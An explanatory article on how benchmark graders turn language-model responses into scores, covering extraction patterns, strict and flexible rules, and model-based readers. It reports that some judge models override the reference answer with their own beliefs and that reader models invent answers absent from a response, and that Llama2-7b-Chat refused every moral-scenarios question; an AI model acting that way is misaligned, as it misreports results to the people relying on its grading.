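# Scoring what a model meant versus what it literally output

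## How a model's written answer becomes a score

A benchmark for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a fixed set of questions, each with a reference answer. An evaluator gives the model the questions, a *grader* marks each response, and the model's score is the share marked correct. The grader may be a short program, a person or another language model. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. Developers also use graders in training, where a model learns to repeat whatever gets a good mark.

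Models often write several paragraphs of working before they reach a result, and a program has to find the answer in that text before it can mark it. Some correct answers appear where the program does not look, or in notation it cannot parse. People designing a grader have to decide when to mark such answers wrong and when to read the response for what the model evidently meant. This choice changes scores and rankings, and it affects what models learn.

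Better models can still return answers that a grader cannot read. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) reports that the grader could not read GPT-5.6 Luna's label for about 15% of the social-media posts the model sorted by signs of anxiety. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a usable label every time on the same prompt.

### From question to mark

The prompt contains the question and usually an instruction on how to format the answer. These instructions vary between evaluators, even for a single benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared the templates that four code libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench both require a last line of the form `Answer: $LETTER`. OpenAI's gpt-oss template calls for one of the four letters but doesn't specify where it should appear. The EleutherAI template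 has no format instruction and only prompts the model to think step by step. A grader that works well with one of these prompts may miss answers that another produces.

After the model responds, the grader performs *extraction*, which means picking out the text it will treat as the answer, such as a letter, a number or a formula. Sometimes it finds nothing that fits, and the evaluator needs a policy for that case.

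The next step is the *equivalence check*, which decides whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference answer. This is trivial for multiple-choice letters, but for almost any other kind of answer the check can reject correct answers. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark with the reference answer "$5" whose grader rejected both "5 dollars" and "$5.00". NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a documentation page for people who write graders, recommends the simplest rule that still accepts every valid answer. For letters, that means an exact match. For text, the program can first remove irrelevant differences, such as capitals and spacing. Decimals need a numerical tolerance, and formulas need symbolic algebra, which can establish that x(x + 1) and x² + x are the same expression.

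The answer then gets a 1 or a 0, and the average over all questions is the score. The score doesn't show whether a 0 came from an extraction failure, an equivalence failure or a wrong answer from the model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found faults at every stage when it re-marked its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that has since closed. According to *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old grader extracted nothing from many correct responses, converted the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 into the number 0, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as unequal. NVIDIA advises keeping extraction and comparison separate in the code so that developers can see which one failed.

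### Accuracy as a formula

Suppose a benchmark has N questions. Write y₁ to y_N for the responses of a model m and r₁ to r_N for the reference answers. Let e be the extraction rule and v the equivalence check, which returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, including when e finds nothing. Then

```
accuracy(m, e, v) = (1/N) × [ v(e(y₁), r₁) + v(e(y₂), r₂) + … + v(e(y_N), r_N) ]
```

The model affects the score only through its responses, and the rule e processes each response before it is compared with the reference. Changing e can therefore change the score even when the responses stay the same. A score describes the model and the rule together, so a statement like "this model gets 62% on the test" is incomplete unless it also specifies the rule.

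*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) makes the same point with a wider formula for the score, S = A(E(I(m, P(D)))). Here D is the set of questions, P the prompt, m the model, I the settings under which it generates text, E extraction and scoring, and A the averaging. In their account, an evaluator who has kept the model's responses can mark them again under a different extraction rule, so any difference in score comes from the rule alone. Changing the prompt or the length limit requires new responses, so the change in score also reflects differences in what the model wrote.

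It helps to isolate one more quantity. The *unreadable rate*, u, is the share of responses from which the grader extracts no answer. If unreadable responses count as wrong, then

```
accuracy = (1 − u) × (accuracy among the answers the grader could read)
```

A low score can come from either factor. Some benchmarks, however, drop unreadable responses from N, which removes the first factor. Berriche and colleagues found a cybersecurity task on which Gemma-4 gave two readable responses out of 1,000. Both were correct, so it scored 100%, where the formula above gives 0.2%. In *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the grader picks an option at random when it finds no answer, so an unreadable response is marked correct about one time in ten.

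### Strict and flexible patterns

Most automatic extraction relies on *regular expressions*, a compact notation for patterns in text that a program can search for. The MMLU-Pro prompt tells the model to finish with "The answer is (X)", and the grader looks for this:

```
answer is \(?([A-J])\)?
```

The words "answer is" match literally. `\(?` and `\)?` match optional opening and closing parentheses. `[A-J]` matches one capital letter from A to J, and the unescaped parentheses around it capture that letter as the answer. The pattern extracts D from "The answer is (D)" and "so the answer is D". It finds no match in "I would choose D", or in "The answer is: D", because of the colon. It also extracts F from "The answer is Faraday's law", because it doesn't require the letter to stand alone.

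If that pattern fails, the MMLU-Pro grader tries a second one that accepts "Answer: D". If both fail, it picks an answer at random. *ABCD* (2026), which used close variants of these patterns, reports that the first pattern matched more than 95% of outputs for most models.

*Strict marking* means counting an answer only if it is in the required form. The well-known strict rule for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accepts a number only after four hash signs, as in "#### 18". The training library Oumi keeps this rule in the same function as a flexible one, which takes the last number anywhere in the text. A comment in the code notes that the strict rule "also tests the formatting of the model", since an answer needs both the right number and the right layout to count. ByteDance's training library verl, where this code originated, used only the strict rule for a table of published results,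 and verl's *Algorithm Baselines* says that more flexible extraction might have raised the scores.

The flexible rule's pattern matches runs of digits, full stops and commas, so it splits "7/9" into two numbers and keeps the 9. From "The answer is 18." it extracts "18." with the full stop, and the grader then rejects this correct answer because it requires an exact character match. XTuner, another training library, has the same pair of rules but applies them only to the last 300 characters of the response.

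Many graders now try a list of patterns in order, from the most specific to the loosest. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) lists the hash signs first, then an answer in a LaTeX box (the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, which models often put around a result), then the words "the answer is", and finally the last standalone number. This left fewer than 0.1% of responses unreadable. Hugging Face's replacement grader also works this way, with patterns that run from a full closing sentence down to any bare number (*Probing Memes in LLMs*, 2026). If one pattern matches in several places, the grader tries the last match first, according to the documentation for *Math-Verify*.

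Taking the last match is a sensible default because models work towards their answers. But loose patterns also pick up incidental text, and people who write graders spend much of their effort excluding it. The grader in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) needs a special exclusion for responses that begin "A: Let's think step by step", where "A" stands for "Answer", not option A. *Probing Memes in LLMs* describes a grader for another multiple-choice test, MMLU-Redux, that accepts weaker clues, such as a letter in bold type, only if there is exactly one match in the whole response.

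All of these rules match characters. *Reading for intent* means scoring the *intended answer*, the one that a careful reader of the whole response would attribute to the model. The term does not refer to what went on inside the model. People can read this way, but a benchmark run produces thousands of responses, so evaluators often use a *model-based reader*, a language model that extracts or judges another model's answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used a grader that tried a series of patterns first, with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as a backup. It extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses.

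### Seven answers to one question

Suppose a model is asked "What is 7/10 + 7/100 + 7/1000 + …?", for which the right answer is 7/9. The prompt tells it to end with "The final answer is X. I hope it is correct.", the sentence that the Open LLM Leaderboard required for its mathematics problems. The strict rule accepts only what the model writes in place of X. The flexible rule takes the last number or fraction anywhere in the text. Unlike the GSM8K version, it can read fractions, including those in LaTeX. Both rules pass the result to the same equivalence check, which tolerates a difference of one part in a million.

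| How the response ends | What is wrong with its form | Strict rule | Flexible rule | Reading for intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The final answer is 7/9. I hope it is correct." | Nothing | Right | Right | Right |
| `\boxed{\frac{7}{9}}` | Misplaced | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "So the series adds up to 7/9." | Misplaced | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "The final answer is 0.778. I hope it is correct." | Written differently | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on the question |
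| "The final answer is 7/9 or 9/7. I hope it is correct." | Several answers | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "This gives 7/9. The final answer is 9/7. I hope it is correct." | Reasoning and conclusion in conflict | Wrong | Wrong | Disputed |
| "The sum is 7/9. To check, 7 ÷ 9 = 0.7" | Unfinished | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

On these seven responses alone, the model would score 14% under the strict rule and 43% under the flexible one. A careful reader would score it between 57% and 86%, depending on how they judged the two open cases.

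Six of the seven are *malformed answers*, meaning they are not in the form that the prompt asked for or the grader expects. How a fair grader should treat each one depends on how it is malformed.

An answer is *misplaced* if it would pass the equivalence check but appears where the extraction rule does not search. The plain sentence in the table resembles a real case. Hugging Face shows a response that gave 7/9 as the sum of an infinite geometric series in an ordinary sentence, from which the old leaderboard grader extracted nothing. The grader also extracted nothing from boxed answers. When a user asked about a suspiciously low mathematics score (ChuckMcSneed, in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*), the maintainers replied that answers outside the format "aren't counted", even if mathematically correct. Whether an answer is misplaced depends on the rule as much as on the response, and the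 rule does not always match the prompt. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark that asks for a software vulnerability's severity code on the final line, while its extractor takes the last such code anywhere in the response. The two readings disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a code.

An answer is *written differently* when the grader finds it but its notation or precision differs from the reference. In the 0.778 case, reading for intent establishes only that the model gave 0.778, evidently 7/9 rounded to three places. The equivalence check must still determine whether a rounded value is acceptable. The difference is about 0.0002, far outside the tolerance. Most people would accept the rounded value for an engineering quantity, but not for a question that asks for an exact fraction.

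Multiple-choice questions allow one more kind, *label and text in conflict*. If the same question offers (A) 9/7 and (B) 7/9, a model might write "The answer is (A) 7/9." The MMLU-Pro pattern extracts the A and discards the rest. A human marker would notice that the letter and value contradict each other and have to choose which to believe.

In the *several answers* case, the response offers more than one candidate without choosing one. The strict rule captures the whole phrase "7/9 or 9/7", which is not a single value. The flexible rule takes the last value, so it would give credit for "9/7 or 7/9" but not for "7/9 or 9/7". A careful reader gives credit for neither, because the model didn't choose one answer.

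The hardest answers to score are those whose reasoning and conclusion conflict. For example, the working may reach 7/9 while the last line gives 9/7. The model may have miscopied its result or ended on a wrong answer, so reasonable markers can disagree about the score.

An *unfinished* response is cut off before the model has completed it, often for reasons outside the model. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark that stops generation at the first line break, which one model reached while still reasoning, before it had given any answer. Epoch AI found that some companies that host models cut responses off below the limit evaluators had requested. In the table, the flexible rule extracts the half-written 0.7 as the answer. A grader reading for intent would credit 7/9 because the response states it and nothing contradicts it, though a stricter grader might object that the model could have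 changed its answer after finishing the check.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, published in November 2026, sorts 1,440 responses from ten models to a task that required JSON, a standard format for structured data. Of these, 897 were in the strict form, and a program could repair another 269 mechanically, for instance by correcting the syntax. Another 121 were unreadable for other reasons, and 72 were cut off. The remaining 81 were errors from the service that ran the model, so there was no answer to read.

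### Wrong rejection and wrong acceptance

A grader makes a *wrong rejection* (a false negative) when it marks a correct answer wrong, and a *wrong acceptance* (a false positive) when it marks a wrong or missing answer right. These errors correspond to what NVIDIA describes as the main risk in designing a grader, a rule that is too strict or too permissive.

Loosening a scoring rule only roughly trades wrong rejections for wrong acceptances. The strict rule in the example makes wrong rejections but few wrong acceptances, because a wrong answer seldom appears as 7/9 in the required sentence. The flexible rule makes both errors. It rejects the unfinished response, which contained the right answer, and it would accept a response that ended "The final answer is 9/7. I hope it is correct. (A common mistake is to write 7/9.)" A model-based reader would probably score that response correctly, but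 when a response stops just short of the result, the reader may finish the calculation itself and credit the model with the answer.

How often either error occurs varies widely. When experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers for *MMLU-Pro*, they attributed only 1% to faulty extraction and another 5% to the model's failing to choose an option. Wrong rejection hardly mattered for that model on that test, but it accounted for most of the recorded errors of models whose boxed answers the old leaderboard failed to extract.

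Audits of this sort look mainly for correct answers that the grader rejected. Wang and colleagues had people check 1,280 of their grader's decisions, and the reviewers agreed with 98.7% of them. On nearly all of the benchmarks, though, the reviewers saw only responses that the grader had marked wrong or could not read. This is a good way to find wrong rejections, but it cannot find wrong answers that the grader accepted. NVIDIA recommends testing a grader before use on prepared cases: a near miss that must be marked wrong, an ambiguous answer, and a response with several final-answer markers.

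## What it means to say a model "meant" an answer

Reading for intent works only if two markers can look at the same response and name the same intended answer. The careful reader who attributes that answer has the question, the instructions and the whole response, but doesn't know which answer is correct. Sometimes the evidence doesn't favour any one answer. The response then has no intended answer, and a careful reader says so. In symbols:

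```
intended answer = R(q, C, y), which is either one answer or "none"
```

R is the careful reader, q is the question with its instructions, C is the list of options if there is one, and y is the response. The brackets do not include the reference answer r, the model m, or any other response m might give.

### What a speaker means and what the words mean

The philosopher Paul Grice, in his 1957 paper *Meaning* and in later lectures, separated what a speaker means from what the speaker's words mean. The two usually coincide, but they differ in irony, hints and plain mistakes. In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop calls someone "as headstrong as an allegory on the banks of the Nile". She means an alligator, though an allegory is a kind of story, and the audience easily works this out.

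In Grice's theory, what a speaker means depends on the speaker's intentions. Roughly, to mean something is to speak with the intention of producing a belief in the hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. An evaluator who adopted the whole theory would have to decide whether language models have intentions, which is disputed. But scoring an answer requires only Grice's account of how hearers, who can't inspect a speaker's intentions either, work out what the speaker meant. He held that they do so from the ordinary meaning of the words, the context, shared background knowledge, and a presumption that the speaker is trying to cooperate.

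A marker can do the same with a model's response, much as examiners do with students' scripts. The marker reads the response in the context of the question and options, and presumes that it is an attempt at the question. "The model meant 7/9" is then shorthand for "a careful reader takes this response to give 7/9 as its answer". Anyone can check that claim by reading the response, and no discovery about the network's internal workings would refute it.

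The theatre audience corrects "allegory" partly because they assume Mrs Malaprop knows what lives in rivers. That assumption is harmless in conversation but not in a test, where the evaluator is trying to find out whether the model has the relevant knowledge. A marker who reasons "it must have known better than that" gives credit for knowledge the model hasn't shown. Markers may use any background knowledge they need to understand the response, except the knowledge that the question tests.

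### Knowledge, second answers and the reader's own opinion

A model may hold information that its response doesn't give. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that Llama2-7b-Chat, an early open model from Meta, refused every question in the moral scenarios subject of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Its written responses failed the subject completely, scoring far below the answers taken from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. Those probabilities may show that the model had some relevant knowledge. It still gave no answer, so the intended answer to those questions is "none".

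A response can also pick the right option for bad reasons. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) rated multiple-choice responses by hand, recording both the option chosen and whether the response as a whole was correct. A program that only compared option letters agreed with their ratings of the option on 98.1% of responses and with their ratings of the whole response on 85.6%. Most of the gap came from right options with wrong justifications. The researchers settled the program's extraction rules after they had finished rating, so both figures may be slightly high. The intended answer in those cases is the right option, but a benchmark designed to give credit for understanding has to mark the justification as well.

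The intended answer also differs from what the model would say if someone asked again. Evaluators often run models with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and C on the next. Each response has its own intended answer. A second response may be good evidence of what the first meant, but it can also change the answer.

The hardest part of judging what a model meant is setting aside one's own view of the right answer. A reader who knows that the answer is Europe will tend to find Europe in an ambiguous response. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by hiding the reference answer and the model's name from the people who read the responses. Hiding the reference doesn't help much if the reader can solve the question unaided. A simple way to check for this is to keep the question fixed and edit the response so that it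 argues for a different option. The reader's attribution should change with the edit. If it stays on the correct option, the reader is answering the question instead of interpreting the response.

### Where the evidence is, and how each kind fails

The final line is usually the best evidence, but it can mislead even when the model has stated its answer clearly. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee et al., 2025) shows a response from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that ended with the text of an option instead of its letter. A rule that looked for the last standalone capital letter took the "C" from a unit of measurement in that text. When a question asks which option is *not* correct, the model may call several options correct before it reaches the one it rejects, and a rule that searches for "correct" can pick up one of those.

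When the final line is missing or unclear, a reader can turn to the reasoning. The reasoning contains every answer the model considered, including those it dropped, so the order of the answers matters. If the model gives a wrong answer and then corrects it, the corrected answer is clearly the intended one. Reasoning is much weaker evidence when the model never finishes it. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses that Jo and colleagues collected from five reasoning models reached the limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) before the reasoning was finished, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself.

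Molfese and colleagues told their annotators to record no valid answer when a response's option letter and option text conflict. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark answers, and their rule counts a response as incorrect if unrelated option text follows the right letter. Both rules give a mark of zero, but the first treats the answer as unclear and the second treats it as wrong.

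A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so some evaluators ignore the written response and take the option letter with the highest probability at the point where the answer should begin. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared this method with the written answers of six open chat models on MMLU. The two disagreed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7b and on 51.4% for Llama2 7B, whose accuracy was 41.0% from its text and 34.9% from the letter probabilities. On survey questions, the probabilities were very sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt included a sample question that ended "Answer: C", C became the most likely letter for Llama2 70B about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. These are old models, and in the Llama2 family the disagreement was smaller for larger models. But even with current models, an evaluator who reads the letter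 probabilities before the model has reasoned gets the answer it would have given without reasoning.

### Asking the model a second time

Jo and colleagues tried a different source of evidence by asking the model to restate its answer. They first showed how much depended on the extraction rule by giving MMLU to the five reasoning models and applying five rules, each of which takes the last match to allow for self-correction.

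| Rule | What it reads as the answer |
|---|---|
| strict-match | Whatever follows "The answer is", "The answer:" or "The final answer:" |
| flexible-extract | A letter from A to D in parentheses |
| instructed-format | A letter in the form `"answer": "C"`, which an extra line in the prompt requests |
| answer-is-correct | A letter in any of a longer list of phrasings, such as "X should be the answer" |
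| last-extract | A capital letter from A to D that stands alone |

The ranking of the three Qwen3 models, which have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, changed with the scoring rule. From best to worst, strict-match ranked them 8B, 32B, 14B; flexible-extract ranked them 8B, 14B, 32B; and answer-is-correct ranked them 14B, 32B, 8B. When Jo and colleagues chose the most favourable rule for each model, 14B led with 83.8%, and 32B and 8B tied at 82.1%.

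Their alternative, Answer Regeneration, works like this:

1. The model answers the question in its reasoning mode, and the evaluator keeps everything it wrote.
2. The evaluator builds a new prompt out of the original question, the complete first response and the word "Answer:".
3. The same model continues from that point with its reasoning mode switched off.
4. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator takes the option letter with the highest probability. On other questions, the model writes a short answer, and a simple rule strips out the formatting and compares it with the reference.

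The letter probabilities are better evidence here than in the older method, because the prompt now includes the model's own reasoning. The Qwen3 scores became 87.1% for 32B, 85.0% for 14B and 83.3% for 8B. Jo and colleagues take the new order as a sign of accuracy, since larger models in a family usually do better. That argument is weak by itself, because it assumes what a benchmark is supposed to measure. Their manual check is better evidence. They read the original responses in 300 cases where the regenerated and extracted answers differed, and the responses supported the regenerated answer far more often. In a similar check on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, regeneration was right in 16.3% of the disagreements and the extraction rule in 6.1%, so both were wrong in more than three quarters of them.

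Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer can differ from the one the response explicitly stated. In that case, the regenerated answer is plainly not the one the first response intended. The same problem is harder to see when the reasoning is unfinished. Jo and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method can choose an answer when the response never gave one. This is useful for measuring how well a model does with a final prompt to commit, but a reader trying to interpret the first response is given an answer that it didn't contain.

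Jo and colleagues had other models do the regenerating, which gives some indication of how often the second step solves the question instead of reading the response. When Qwen3-0.6B regenerated answers from Qwen3-32B's responses, the score was 86.3%, close to the 87.1% that Qwen3-32B got with its own. Qwen3-8B, a much bigger model than the 0.6B, gets only 72.2% on MMLU without reasoning, so the 0.6B model must mostly have been reading the answers from the responses. But R1-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five reasoning models, scored 68.8% when it regenerated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did it. Qwen3-8B may be better at reading answers from responses, and it may also have answered some questions that R1-Llama-8B had not. The scores can't separate the two explanations, and Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps.

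A more cautious design makes a second request only when the first attempt at extraction fails. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of how models make environmental decisions, tight length limits left about 95% of responses from two reasoning models unreadable. The researchers let the models finish reasoning, extracted each choice into a fixed structure, and asked one follow-up question if that failed. They also labelled each answer with the method that produced it. At least 96% of each affected model's responses became readable, and the labels let anyone recompute the results without the follow-up answers.

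### Four annotators and a thousand responses

The definition assumes that careful readers mostly agree. Molfese and colleagues tested this. They ran eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of 5,700 MMLU questions. They used four kinds of prompt: one with no format instruction, one with an instruction to reason before answering, one with an instruction to output only "Answer: [label]", and one with five worked examples. Then they sampled 1,000 responses, 250 for each kind.

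Four doctoral students each read 400 responses, 200 of which were common to all four. For each response, the annotator recorded A, B, C, D or "no valid answer". The guidelines allowed an implicit answer if the reasoning was coherent, and required annotators to give a reason whenever they found no valid answer.

Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by luck:

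```
kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators' average kappa, multiplied by 100, was 98.5. If the four letters are about equally common, that means they agreed on roughly 99 out of 100 responses. The table shows how well the annotators agreed with one another and with each automatic method. The xFinder rows are for two language models that other researchers had trained specifically to extract answers.

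| Method | No format instruction | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 92.5 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 | 86.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 |
| Other annotators | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

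Almost any method works when the format is fixed. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the patterns fell by nearly 14 points and the larger xFinder model by nearly 9, but the annotators fell by less than 2. So people could read a fair amount of what the programs missed. However, the annotators worked from a written guide with examples of each kind of invalid response. Their agreement shows that people can apply one set of rules consistently, but people without the guide might have chosen different rules, especially for responses that contradict themselves.

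They found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 responses:

| Reason | No format instruction | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting answers | 5 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| Cut off at the length limit | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Irrelevant, or no option accepted | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Refused to answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Letter and text in conflict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

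Half of the 58 came from the prompt that asked for reasoning. Responses to that prompt require the most interpretation from a reader, and they contain no answer more often than responses to the other prompts.

### Readers that supply an answer

*xFinder* (2024) presents a model meant to replace brittle extraction patterns, and reports that its smallest version extracted the right answer 93.42% of the time, against 74.38% for the patterns in the best existing evaluation framework. The model was also trained to return "no valid answer" when a response had none. When Molfese and colleagues examined the cases where xFinder and their annotators disagreed, they found that its main failure was naming an answer where the annotators had found none.

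In one real example, the question was which of four statements about the function x³ + 2x² − 9x − 18 is true. The response discussed each option in turn and called each one correct. The annotators recorded no valid answer, but xFinder returned A. That happens to be right, because the function factors into (x + 2)(x − 3)(x + 3) and so has three real roots, and the model got a mark for the response.

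Molfese and colleagues built a larger test from responses like these. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to create two sets. For the first, it replaced the final answer in existing responses and left the reasoning unchanged. For the second, it wrote responses that argued for several options at once. The researchers checked the responses by hand and kept 1,000 of each kind. The larger xFinder model returned "no valid answer" for 1.9% of the responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer and 10.9% of those that argued for several options. The smaller xFinder model did so for 0.6% and 0.9%.

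The figures for contradictory reasoning need careful interpretation. In one example, the edited response first says the correct answer is "A. A smear" of toothpaste, then explains that dentists recommend a pea-sized amount, which is option B. A reader who returns A has followed the only explicitly stated answer. Whether that is an error depends on how contradictions should count, which evaluators disagree about. Responses that argue for several options leave much less room for disagreement, and xFinder missed about nine in ten or more of them.

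A third experiment tested whether the readers were solving the questions themselves. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder artificial responses that didn't choose an option. Two versions listed all the options and said that one was correct and easy to spot. The third said "The correct option is:" followed by the whole list. On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder model named an option for 58.9%, 54.0% and 15.3% of the three versions. The option it named was correct 68% to 75% of the time, and 77% to 90% of the time on two easier science tests. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the larger model was clearly using its own knowledge. The smaller model named an option in up to 96.9% of cases, but on MMLU-Redux it was right only 23% to 29% of the time, close to guessing.

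The two failures distort a score by different amounts. Suppose a share n of responses has no intended answer, the reader names an option for a share a of those, and it is right with probability p. Then

```
undeserved gain in accuracy = n × a × p
```

The prompt that asked for reasoning produced 29 responses without a valid answer out of 250, so n is 11.6%. A reader that always named an option would add about 8 points if it was right 70% of the time, and about 3 if it was right 25% of the time. These are worst-case figures, because neither reader named an option for every artificial response. The models that most often fail to answer would gain the most.

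Other researchers saw the same behaviour in their own graders. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports that small reader models often inferred the correct answer from their own knowledge instead of extracting the one given, so the researchers returned to pattern matching. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) describes a larger model, GPT-4o, occasionally answering the question itself when the response was unclear, so the researchers hid the question from it. Hiding the question prevents this, but if the options are hidden too, the reader can't match a response of "fornix" to its letter.

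### Do stronger readers do better?

On ordinary responses, larger reader models are very accurate. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and measured 95–99% accuracy against human annotation, depending on the task. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports 98–99% on 100 logic responses, but GPT-4o checked the results first, and a person reviewed only the five cases it flagged and ten others. In the one clear mistake, the response revised part of its answer midway and the reader kept the old version.

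These averages barely reflect responses without an answer, which are rare in most samples. Once the extraction patterns are reasonably good, such responses make up most of those from which the patterns extract nothing. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes 160 responses on a Korean dataset from which the program had extracted nothing, and only two of them contained a valid answer. If a model were used to read only the responses left over, the correct output would almost always be "none".

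Liu and colleagues tested that ability with a benchmark of 2,817 responses, each of which the grader must label correct, incorrect or invalid. Invalid covers responses that are cut off, repetitive or refusals, as well as faulty questions. They made the set hard by removing the cases on which small models agreed. GPT-4o got 67.7% of the labels right and DeepSeek-V3 got 74.4%. Both did noticeably worse on invalid responses than on the other two kinds, and often missed truncation and repetition. Liu and colleagues' own 32-billion-parameter verifier, which they had trained on such cases, reached 89.4%, so training helps, at least on the kinds of failure it covered.

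*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how readers are pulled towards their own opinion. The study gave thirteen judge models a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, asked whether the candidate matched the reference, and then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that follows instructions should accept candidates that match the wrong reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, with references swapped at random, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning seems to account for much of the improvement, since Qwen3-30B dropped by 49.3 points without its reasoning mode and by 13.8 with it. The drop almost vanished when the swapped reference matched what the judge believed, so the judges understood the task but let their beliefs override it. The experiment tests the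 equivalence check and not extraction, and random swaps produce some absurd references. Still, a judge that overrides a written reference has even more freedom with an ambiguous response.

Yeom and colleagues found a similar bias in M-Prometheus-14B, an open judge model, which marked 66.0% of their multiple-choice sample correct, while human reviewers marked 37.9% correct. The gap is partly due to the reviewers' stricter standard, as they also rejected right options with wrong justifications. Comparing letters alone would have given 51.6%, still more than 14 points below the judge's figure. The judge accepted 55 responses whose chosen option the reviewers had marked wrong. Its errors also varied by language, shrinking the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8.

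Telling the reader that it may decline is not enough either. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four recent judge models on fact-checking and let them answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. The prompt explained the label in detail, told the judges not to pick a side in such cases, and included three demonstrations. They still picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims the dataset labels as conflicting. When asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong this way. Reading a model's response is a different task, but the result suggests asking the reader whether a response supports more than one answer before asking which answer it gives.

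*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) prints an extraction prompt that forbids the model reading the response to solve the question and lets it report that it found no clear answer. This prohibition may not be enough, since detailed instructions and worked examples did not stop the judges in Lee and colleagues' study from overriding the reference. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) does not use a model to read responses. Its extractor accepts an answer only if the response states it explicitly, such as in a box or after "the answer is". Otherwise it extracts nothing and counts the response as wrong. This method will reject some implicit answers that a person would have accepted, but it can't invent an answer.

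### Hard cases

One response in Molfese and colleagues' sample answers a question about where archaeologists have found most Venus figurines, small prehistoric statues of women. It says that most of them, over 70%, come from Europe, but it ends with "Answer: B. Africa". The correct answer is option A, Europe. The letter and the text in the last line match, so the model has not simply attached the wrong letter to Europe.

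There are three defensible readings. A reader who trusts the reasoning would take the answer to be Europe and give the mark. A grader following Liu and colleagues' prompt would compare only the final answer and ignore errors in the reasoning, and so would take Africa and mark the response wrong. Molfese and colleagues' annotators found no valid answer, which also scores zero. The last two readings would lead to different scores if the reasoning had argued for Africa and the last line had said "Answer: A. Europe", because a grader would then give the mark under the final-answer rule but not under the annotators' rule.

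The definition supports the annotators. The response doesn't show whether the model miswrote its conclusion or reached one that its reasoning did not support. Choosing Europe means assuming that a model that could write the reasoning could not have meant Africa, and a test shouldn't be that charitable. The final-answer rule is easy to apply consistently, and a prompt that asks for a last line in a set form makes clear where the model should give its answer. These are practical reasons to adopt it as a marking rule, but they don't show that the response as a whole meant Africa.

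The annotators' guide is less convincing when an answer's letter and text conflict. Its example is "The capital of France is A. Paris", where A is Berlin and Paris is C. The guide calls this invalid, but the sentence makes a complete claim about the capital of France, and a careful reader would conclude that the model meant Paris. An evaluator might still give no credit because matching options to letters is part of the task, but that is a decision about what to test, not about what the model meant. Only two of the 1,000 responses had such a conflict, so the choice barely affected scores in this sample.

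Another response runs out of space. The question is about the formal language of strings made of some sequence of 0s and 1s written twice in a row. The response ends at "context-sensitive, but not context", where the missing part is obviously "-free". Anyone who knows the subject could then infer option B, that some Turing machine accepts the language but no pushdown automaton does, because pushdown automata accept exactly the context-free languages. But the response hasn't taken that step, and knowing it is part of what the question tests, so the annotators were right to record no answer. The unfinished response about 7/9, by contrast, had already stated its value.

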